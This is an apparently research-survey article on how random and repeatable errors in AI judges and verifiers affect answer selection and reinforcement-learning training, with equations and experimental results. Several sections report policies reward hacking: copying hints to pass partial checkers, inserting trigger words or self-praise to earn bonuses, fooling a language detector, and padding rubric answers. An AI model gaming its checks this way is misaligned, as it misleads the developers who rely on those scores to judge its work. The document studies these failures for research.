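Tan and colleagues point out that on hard questions, human raters may favour a longer or more plausible-seeming answer over a correct one. Suppose a human rater and an AI judge compare 100 pairs of answers. Both pick the correct answer in 60 pairs. In the other 40, both pick the more polished answer, which is correct half the time. They agree on all 100 pairs but are right on only 80.

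Norman and colleagues' AI judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, excluding pairs the experts called a tie. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was much lower, at 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to this correction, but a more likely reason is that kappa also counts the ties, which judges may often miss. If chance agreement were about a third, as the researchers suggest, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.78.

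The more serious problem is that MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, barely separates good judges from poor ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released over about two years, have kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on it. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, they score 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. A developer choosing among them by MT-Bench would have had almost no reason to pick GPT-5.4.

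## What random error does under optimisation

A policy cannot learn to cause random error, but it still does damage when scores decide which answers to keep or reinforce. Real AI judges repeat most of their mistakes, so researchers usually study random error on its own by flipping some correct verdicts at random.

### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to apply optimisation pressure is to have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. How much this helps depends on the judge's reliability, R (the share of the variance in its scores that is not random error).

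Suppose the true quality of a model's answers to one question follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds an independent error that also follows a bell curve. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1/√R. The highest of n scores lies, on average, m of these standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on n. The winning answer therefore looks better than average by m/√R. But on average only a share R of a score's distance from the mean is real, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives:

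true gain = R × (m ÷ √R) = √R × m

For 16 answers, m is 1.77.

| Judge | Reliability | Apparent gain | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Average of four independent scores | 0.8 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| One score | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

With a reliability of 0.5, selection achieves 71% of the gain it would with a perfect judge, and half of the apparent gain is error. This can't be detected from the scores alone, because the noisy judge's winner has a higher score than the perfect judge's.

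Averaging four scores for each of 16 answers takes 64 calls to the judge and gives a true gain of 1.58. Using those calls to score 64 different answers once each gives a slightly larger gain of 1.66, so it is the better choice if generating answers takes little compute. If generating them takes a lot of compute, averaging is better, because single scoring would need about 48 answers to match its gain.

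Under these assumptions, more answers always help. If the judge makes rare but large errors, more answers can reduce the true gain, even when the errors are completely random. Suppose a judge is perfect except that one time in 100 it malfunctions and gives an answer the highest possible score, whatever its quality. The chance of at least one malfunction is 15% with 16 answers and 63% with 100. Whenever a malfunction happens, the winner is no better than an answer picked at random. The true gain peaks at about 1.5 with 20 to 25 answers, then falls to 0.9 with 100 and almost to zero with 1,000.

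### From picking answers to training

An accept-or-reject judge limits how much selection can improve a model's answers. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to hard questions are good, and the judge accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 80 good ones and 180 bad ones. An accepted answer therefore has a 31% chance of being good, and generating more answers doesn't raise that chance.

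A judge that gives finer scores allows a higher cutoff as the number of answers grows, but the result then depends on how often bad answers score above the highest cutoffs. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that tests with few answers cannot predict this.

Training can get past the ceiling because each update changes the answers that the model writes next. In a simpler method than GRPO, a developer could retrain the model each round to imitate whatever the judge accepted. The judge is four times as likely to accept a good answer as a bad one, so each round would multiply the odds of a good answer by four. The share of good answers would rise from 10% to 31%, then 64%, 88% and 97%. This works only if the judge makes fresh mistakes each round. If it kept accepting the same bad answers, the model would learn to write those.

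### An equation for GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how random errors affect GRPO training. The equation depends on Youden's index, J = a − b, where a is the share of good answers that the judge accepts and b is the share of bad answers that it accepts. For the judge above, J is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are bad. The judge accepts a share q = a(1 − p) + bp of all the answers, and its 0-or-1 verdicts have a standard deviation of σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages in GRPO are then:

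good answers: (a − q) ÷ σ(p) = Jp ÷ σ(p)

bad answers: (b − q) ÷ σ(p) = −J(1 − p) ÷ σ(p)

The gap between them is J/σ(p). Two more factors determine how fast this gap changes the policy. Training needs both good and bad answers to compare, which contributes a factor of p(1 − p). The update also acts on the log odds of a bad answer, and a given change in log odds moves p less when p is close to 0 or 1, which contributes another p(1 − p). The result is:

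dp/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ(p)) × p²(1 − p)²

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate. Only J can change sign on the right-hand side, so its sign determines whether the share of bad answers grows or shrinks. The share shrinks if J is above 0 and grows until bad answers dominate if J is below 0. If J is 0, the share doesn't change on average and the policy drifts randomly.

In the example, 69% of the rewarded answers are bad, yet the policy learns in the right direction. The judge accepts 26% of answers overall, so σ(p) is 0.44. Good answers get an average advantage of +1.23 and bad ones get −0.14. The average for bad answers is negative because the judge rejects most of them, and those rejections slightly outweigh the mistaken rewards.

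Learning is slower, though. A perfect judge would produce a gap of 3.33 between good and bad answers here, and this judge produces 1.37, so the policy learns 41% as fast. That rises to 60% when half of the answers are good, then falls to 15% near the end of training, when only 1% are bad.

In the equation, doubling the training time late in a run cuts the remaining bad answers to a quarter with a perfect judge, but only to half with a judge that randomly rejects some good answers. Rad and colleagues nevertheless predict that noise affects only the speed of learning, and that the policy eventually reaches the same end point with any judge whose J is above 0 as it would with a perfect judge.

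The prediction does not hold if the policy never writes a good answer to a question, because p is then 1 and stays at 1, however good the judge is.

### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They checked each program with tests and flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt. The table shows averages of five runs.

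| J | Bad accepted | Good rejected | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the equation predicts. The experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps while accuracy was still rising. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly fast for a judge only slightly worse than chance, possibly because the software gave zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which would have lowered J further as answers got longer.

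Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report greater tolerance of random error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and, for a random share of the questions, flipped the reward for every answer. With 40% of questions flipped, J is 0.2, yet the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

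Much of that rise did not require correct rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to". Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, before the model began to reason for so long that it ran out of space to answer. Accuracy was 5.6 points higher than that peak with clean rewards, and 1.8 points higher with 40% of the rewards flipped. By that measure, the noise removed about two thirds of the benefit of checking the answers.

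MATH-500 is also a poor test for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The equation predicts no systematic gain from random rewards. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the gains mostly did not appear in other model families.

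Llama-3.1-8B also tolerates less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J is 0.4 at that noise level, so the equation predicts slower learning but no collapse.

What a model has already learned seems to matter more than which company made it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that further pretraining on maths made Llama respond to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. So a developer can't assume that a level of noise one model tolerates will be safe for another.

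Lv and colleagues also trained policies on open-ended questions, using reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model had only a 4% net win rate over the one trained with a 75% accurate model, but a clear advantage over the one trained with a 65% accurate model. If the accuracy figures come from equal numbers of better and worse responses, these reward models have J of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. But the reward models' errors weren't random, so these results are only a rough check on the equation.

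### Flipping one answer or the whole group

Lv and colleagues flipped all the answers to a question together because they expected flipping single answers to have little effect on final performance, but they did not test this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flip on short Python problems and found the opposite.

Each program's score was the share of its three tests that it passed. The table shows the best score on 90 separate problems, with a flip rate of 10%.

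| Policy | No flips | Whole groups flipped | Single answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.866 |

Flipping single answers lowered performance by about four points, while flipping whole groups lowered it by less than one. The exact difference is uncertain because the single-answer figures come from only one or two runs each, but there is a good mathematical reason to expect a difference.

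Reversing every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, 90% of the updates push the right way and 10% the wrong way, which leaves 80% of the clean signal on average. If all the answers in a group are bad, reversing the verdicts leaves every advantage at zero, so it does no harm.

When random errors flip the judge's verdicts on single answers, some bad answers get rewarded. If all eight answers in a group are bad, there is a 57% chance that at least one is rewarded. Because these errors are random, their effects on training cancel out over many groups, but they also raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. On a hard question, a perfect judge rewards so few answers that the standard deviation is small, and a rare good answer gets a very large advantage. Random errors remove much of that advantage.

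El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give a formula for the share of the signal that survives:

share of signal left = J × (standard deviation of true rewards ÷ standard deviation of the judge's verdicts)

The table applies it to flips of 10%, for which J is 0.8.

| Good answers to the question | Signal left, single answers flipped | Signal left, whole groups flipped |
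| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 62% | 80% |
| 1% | 26% | 80% |

The effect of random error therefore depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the error rate. A 10% error rate does far more harm on hard questions than on easy ones, and the hard questions are often the ones a developer most wants the policy to learn from.

Real checkers fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of rule-based maths checkers in which failures across eight answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, though some of that correlation may only reflect that certain questions are harder to check.

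Plesner and colleagues also tried higher rates of whole-group flips. Averaged over two late checkpoints, Qwen3 8B lost 0.6 points at 20%, 2.0 points at 30% and 8.4 points at 40%. The confidence intervals are wide, and at 20% the true loss could be as much as 2.9 points. The setup was also forgiving because the researchers never flipped the fixed penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to present the code properly.

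### When a delay becomes a loss

If noise only slowed learning, a developer could make up for it with more computing power. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested whether this works on two small Qwen2.5 models. The researchers trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, added random errors to the rewards, and varied how many answers the models wrote per question. Writing more answers had diminishing returns and did not close the gap with models trained without the added errors.

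This is discouraging for developers who hoped to make up for a poor judge with more computation, but it is not a direct test of the prediction by Rad and colleagues. Noise weakens the average push towards good answers. Generating more answers per question gives a more precise estimate of that push but hardly strengthens it. Training for more steps would be a fairer test.

El Mansouri and colleagues found some of the largest losses from random error. They flipped single answers and trained for a fixed number of passes through the data.

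| Policy and test | Clean | 10% of bad accepted, 20% of good rejected | 30% of bad accepted, 40% of good rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Here a Llama model tolerated noise best and a Qwen model tolerated it worst, the reverse of what Lv and colleagues found.

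El Mansouri and colleagues also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they prove that with such a penalty noise lowers the accuracy that training settles at. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and a noisy judge pushes against it less strongly. In their idealised version of GRPO, the policy settles where:

final odds of a good answer = starting odds × e^(J ÷ (β × σ))

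Here β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts at that point. With a perfect judge, σ shrinks towards zero as the policy improves, so the exponent keeps growing and the policy gets almost everything right. A noisy judge still rejects some answers when all of them are good, so σ stays large.

With the judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, a policy that starts with 10% good answers settles at 55% if β is 0.5 and above 99.9% if β is 0.1. By this formula, the penalty does serious harm only when it is strong.

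The penalty may therefore explain less of El Mansouri and colleagues' losses than the fixed training budget does. They also left out GRPO's usual cap on updates, and Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points. Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues all trained without the penalty. Lv and colleagues also flipped whole groups, as did Plesner and colleagues in their main tests. These differences explain much of why some researchers call imperfect judges good enough while others report large losses.

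### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct the rewards so that they are right on average:

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) ÷ J

For the judge in the example, an accepted answer gets a reward of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6, or −0.33. On average, a good answer then receives 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 and a bad one receives 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, which are the rewards a perfect judge would give.

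This correction has no effect by itself in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the verdicts with an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. In one test with random flips, Qwen3-0.6B reached 78.4% with clean rewards and 75.7% with noisy ones. With noisy rewards, the correction alone gave 75.4%, and both changes together gave 77.9%.

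They also tried the correction with real reward models, turning their scores into accept-or-reject verdicts. One, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting for this raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. With a reward model for code that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for another.

In Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, correcting with one pair of error rates for every question multiplies all the advantages by 1/J. That restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, but it also amplifies the random errors, because the correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. At best, it recovers the clean signal on average. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy rewards and 65.7% with clean ones, so something other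 than the correction must have contributed.

Correcting a judge's scores also requires measuring its error rates. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, estimating a J of 0.6 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 610 good answers and 610 bad ones with known labels. A J of 0.3 takes four times as many, so correcting the worst judges takes the most labelled data.

The labelled answers should also resemble what the policy writes. El Mansouri and colleagues made their bad maths answers by changing numbers in correct ones. A judge may catch those errors more easily than a policy's own mistakes.

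Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, by Cai and colleagues, that needs only the false negative rate. To keep the estimate of that rate current during training, a small verifier rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. In a test where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real checkers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

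The same method failed when the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers, even when the researchers supplied the true error rate. Those errors depend on how the model reasons, so treating them as random doesn't remove them.

### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

Experiments have given conflicting results on which kind of random error is worse. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more damage at a J of 0.3. The policy solved 14.6% of problems when all the errors were false positives and 16.0% when they were all false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives did more damage.

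The equation suggests that both can be right. For a given J, learning is fastest when σ(p) is small, which happens when the judge accepts almost everything or almost nothing. That favours a strict judge, whose errors are false negatives, when most answers are bad, and a lenient one when most are good.

Rad and colleagues' policy started with 12.8% of its programs correct. If every problem were equally hard, then by the equation it would at first learn 2.3 times as fast with the strict judge as with the lenient one. In real groups of eight, the advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because a judge that strict rejects all eight answers in 73% of groups. GSM8K is much easier. Even the one-billion-parameter Llama model in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments reached 66% on it. False negatives should matter more there, as the compute study found.

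Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two error rates, but they say these runs cannot settle the question. Their method introduced each kind of error across a whole group of answers at once, and when only one kind occurred, every answer in the group got the same score. This removed the training signal whichever kind it was, so swapping the two rates made almost no difference to training.

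They also trained Qwen3 8B with two AI judges in place of the tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, but the 4B judge's acceptances were correct less often. The policy trained with the 4B judge reached a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the 30B judge. These results don't establish that false positives caused the gap, because each judge scored a different policy's outputs, and a policy that writes more bad code gives its judge more chances to accept some. The 4B judge's scores also kept rising while its policy got worse at the real tests. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger would cause this, but random flips would not be expected to.

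## What repeatable error does under optimisation

A judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones can train a good model if its mistakes are random. Each round of retraining on the answers the judge accepts raises the share of good answers.

Suppose another judge has the same error rates but makes the same mistakes every time, always accepting certain kinds of answer and always rejecting the rest. If 10% of the model's answers are good at the start, the first round of retraining raises that share to 31%, as it would with random mistakes. But the model now writes only the kinds of answer this judge accepts, so the acceptance rate has risen from 26% to 100% and further rounds leave the share of good answers at 31%. A test on a fixed set of answers would have given the two judges the same score.

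### Why accepted errors can take over

In reinforcement learning, the share of bad answers among those the judge accepts can also rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a judge that accepts every good answer and some bad ones, and gives both the same reward. Even with equal rewards, training reinforces common answers more often than rare ones, which can increase the bad answers' share.

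In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each of three kinds of answer: good, wrongly accepted and rejected. Their equation then reduces to:

rate of change in the log odds of a wrongly accepted answer against a good one = share rejected × (share wrongly accepted − share good)

If 18% of a model's answers are wrongly accepted and 10% are good, training increases the ratio of wrongly accepted answers to good ones. With enough training, the model produces only wrongly accepted answers. If good answers are the more common kind, it eventually produces only good ones.

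A real language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each kind of answer, so an update that makes good answers more likely can also make wrongly accepted ones more likely, which moves the tipping point away from an even split. In one simulation, when wrongly accepted answers made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, the true reward rose along with the judge's score. When they made up 50%, the true reward fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose at first and then fell, so a developer who checked only early in training would have seen real progress and missed the later decline.

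Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying is probably easier to learn than applying the rules, which would explain why the model came to favour it after starting with equal numbers of examples of each.

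### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before AI judges were common. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised policies against the smaller models.

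At first both scores rose. Then the true reward peaked and fell while the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gain in true reward:

picking the best of n answers: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how fast the errors reduce that gain. With best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 30 answers, the whole gain would be lost at the best of about 46,000. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

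Optimising against larger reward models, or ones trained on more data, led to higher true rewards. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Random error that follows a bell curve can't produce this fall, since it only makes the true reward rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues concluded that the reward models must have had either some other kind of error or noise with a different distribution.

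*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score despite a penalty on KL divergence, while being no better than the starting model. This can happen when the score's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough.

Suppose the chance that an answer is overrated by more than t points is 1 in t². Only one answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. A policy that learns to write such an answer once in every 1,000 tries raises its average score by at least 1,000 points, even though the other 999 answers are no better than before. The KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02, a tenth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers, so the KL penalty is negligible.

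Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which are safer than heavy-tailed ones. An AI judge that scores from 0 to 10 can't overrate an answer by more than 10 points, so the failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause won't happen with it. But even a small error can distort training if the policy can trigger it in every answer.

The rise and fall also appears in training methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

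These curves show the combined effect of all a reward model's errors. Researchers have since deliberately introduced known errors to find out which ones cause harm.

### Faults planted in a perfect checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so they could add one fault at a time and still measure the true accuracy. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of sums right.

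| Planted fault | Qwen, final accuracy | OLMo, final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
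| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Repeatedly rejecting correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the policy could switch to another format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

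Repeatable false positives did much more harm. When approximate answers passed, the policy soon produced answers that the checker accepted nearly every time. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from and accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

With the trigger word "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code, which it couldn't run, and then made up a result. The checker accepted these answers every time, so training reinforced a method that almost never gave the right answer. The same pattern appeared in three repeats and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

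### Initial frequency and conditional advantage

Two properties of a trigger explain most of the difference between a plateau and a collapse: how often the policy uses it before training, and what Egashira and colleagues call its conditional advantage. Conditional advantage is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get if a perfect checker scored them. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

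They tested about 60 short phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

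People write "to the result" when they work through a sum properly ("add 740.756 to the result"), so training on correct answers makes the phrase more common. The checker wrongly rewards any answer containing it, so further training spreads it to every answer. All answers then earn the reward and learning stops, but by then the policy has learned a fair amount of arithmetic.

The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, and a policy that wrote it was usually repeating the instructions instead of doing the sum. The phrase was common enough at the start that training reinforced it before the policy learned to add. By the end, the policy did little except repeat the prompt.

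The phrase "let me verify" also went with worse answers, but it was half as common. Correct answers without it earned rewards more often, so the policy dropped the phrase and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. This fits the equation above, in which the more common of two rewarded kinds of answer increases relative to the other.

Youden's index, J, doesn't distinguish between these cases. A checker with one of these faults accepts every right answer, so J is 1 minus the share of wrong answers that contain the trigger. At the start, J was therefore between 0.85 and 0.9 for both "to the result" and "reason step by", yet one run ended at 68% and the other at 2%. A checker that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of only 0.5, yet the same model reached 87.4%.

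J also falls towards 0 during training, as the policy puts the trigger into more of its wrong answers. But it can't go below 0 while the checker accepts every right answer. Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors predicts collapse only when J is negative, so it would rule out the collapses that happened here.

A smaller fault isn't always safer. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so that the checker accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the fault now pushed the policy in one direction.

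A fault is less dangerous if it works only some of the time. When the checker accepted "python" answers 50% of the time, the policy didn't exploit the fault. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. This is probably because the policy exploits the fault only while writing "python" earns more reward than doing the sum. At 80% acceptance, it earns less once the policy gets more than 80% of sums right.

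The outcome also depends on the policy. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault did no harm.

### Biases planted in an AI judge

A trigger word could matter less in open-ended work, where a judge weighs many qualities at once, than in sums, which have one right answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding biases to an AI judge's scores. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked the rubric score separately as a stand-in for the true reward.

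They planted four biases in each of two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The policy exploited six of the eight. To measure how closely a bias went with good work, they looked at the first 60 steps and calculated an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature ÷ odds that a poor answer has it

If 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 6% of good answers did.

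| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy found the judge's bias towards a feature sooner when good answers tended to have that feature. Training on the rubric score makes good answers more common, and the feature along with them, so the policy writes it often enough for the judge's bonus to take effect. If the feature is more typical of poor answers, training on the rubric score tends to make it less common, and the bonus has to overcome that first. There were only six runs, but the ordering stayed the same when the researchers changed the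 size of the bonus.

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings in the instructions dataset or the bonus for a particular format in the health dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these features in those datasets and might have found them with longer training.

Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the exploited feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one that rewarded a particular format. That format was hard for the policy to produce. Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time even when directly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

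Self-praise, the bias that the policy found last, did the most damage in both datasets. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1, compared with 44.4 for particular words and 43.2 for blessings. So a feature associated with poor work takes longer to exploit but does more harm once the policy exploits it, much as "python" did in the arithmetic experiments. A developer who stopped a test run at step 400 would have seen no sign of the self-praise bias in either dataset.

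### Errors that judges make without planting

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the errors that two judges made naturally. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking each answer against a rubric. A panel of three leading models checked the same answers but had no effect on the training.

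Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the rubric criteria that the judge now credited but had not at the previous check. They calculated the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to important criteria.

| Judge and subject | New credits that were wrong, early in training | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
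| Strong, medicine | 15% to 21% | No upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19% to 28% | No upward trend |

These shares are much higher than the weak judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers would suggest. When it checked the untrained model's medical answers, only 10.3% of its verdicts wrongly gave credit. (Its false positive rate must have been higher, because that rate counts only unmet criteria.) The comparison isn't exact, because the panel's rules differed slightly between the two tests. But new credits show what the policy gains from training, and with the weak judge, most of what it gained late in training was undeserved.

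The policy also got worse on HealthBench, an outside measure. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge to about the same extent.

The weak judge made ordinary mistakes. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The proportions of these mistakes stayed nearly the same throughout training and were similar for the strong judge, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The policy could benefit from them just by writing answers that touched on the right topics, which gave the judge more chances to give undeserved credit.

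After training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things, so a policy could raise its score by adding claims. This is a repeatable error in the rubric, and a judge that applies the rubric perfectly passes it on in full. The error might not show up on HealthBench, which also scores answers by rubric.

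Judges that do well on fixed tests can fail in the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a small judge specially trained to check maths answers. It did well on a fixed set, but after about 450 training steps its scores diverged from those of GPT-4o, which was used as a reference, and the policy's accuracy then collapsed. The same model without the special training caused no such collapse. In other training runs, judges have accepted answers with no content.

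### Which errors spread to new questions

An error can affect only the training questions or change how the policy answers new ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) separated these effects in 814 training runs. The runs trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and different ones for testing.

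When the grader's mistakes were specific to individual answers, the policy learned to exploit them only on the training questions. In one experiment, the grader accepted a fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen without any pattern. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance.

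Errors did spread to questions outside the training set when a judge rejected most of the correct answers to one kind of question. The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, and Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training. One AI judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The researchers had set it to accept only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98, so it rejected Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it put at 0.96. Before training, Llama also correctly named 187 former capitals that were not in the training set. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, while still naming nearly all present-day capitals.

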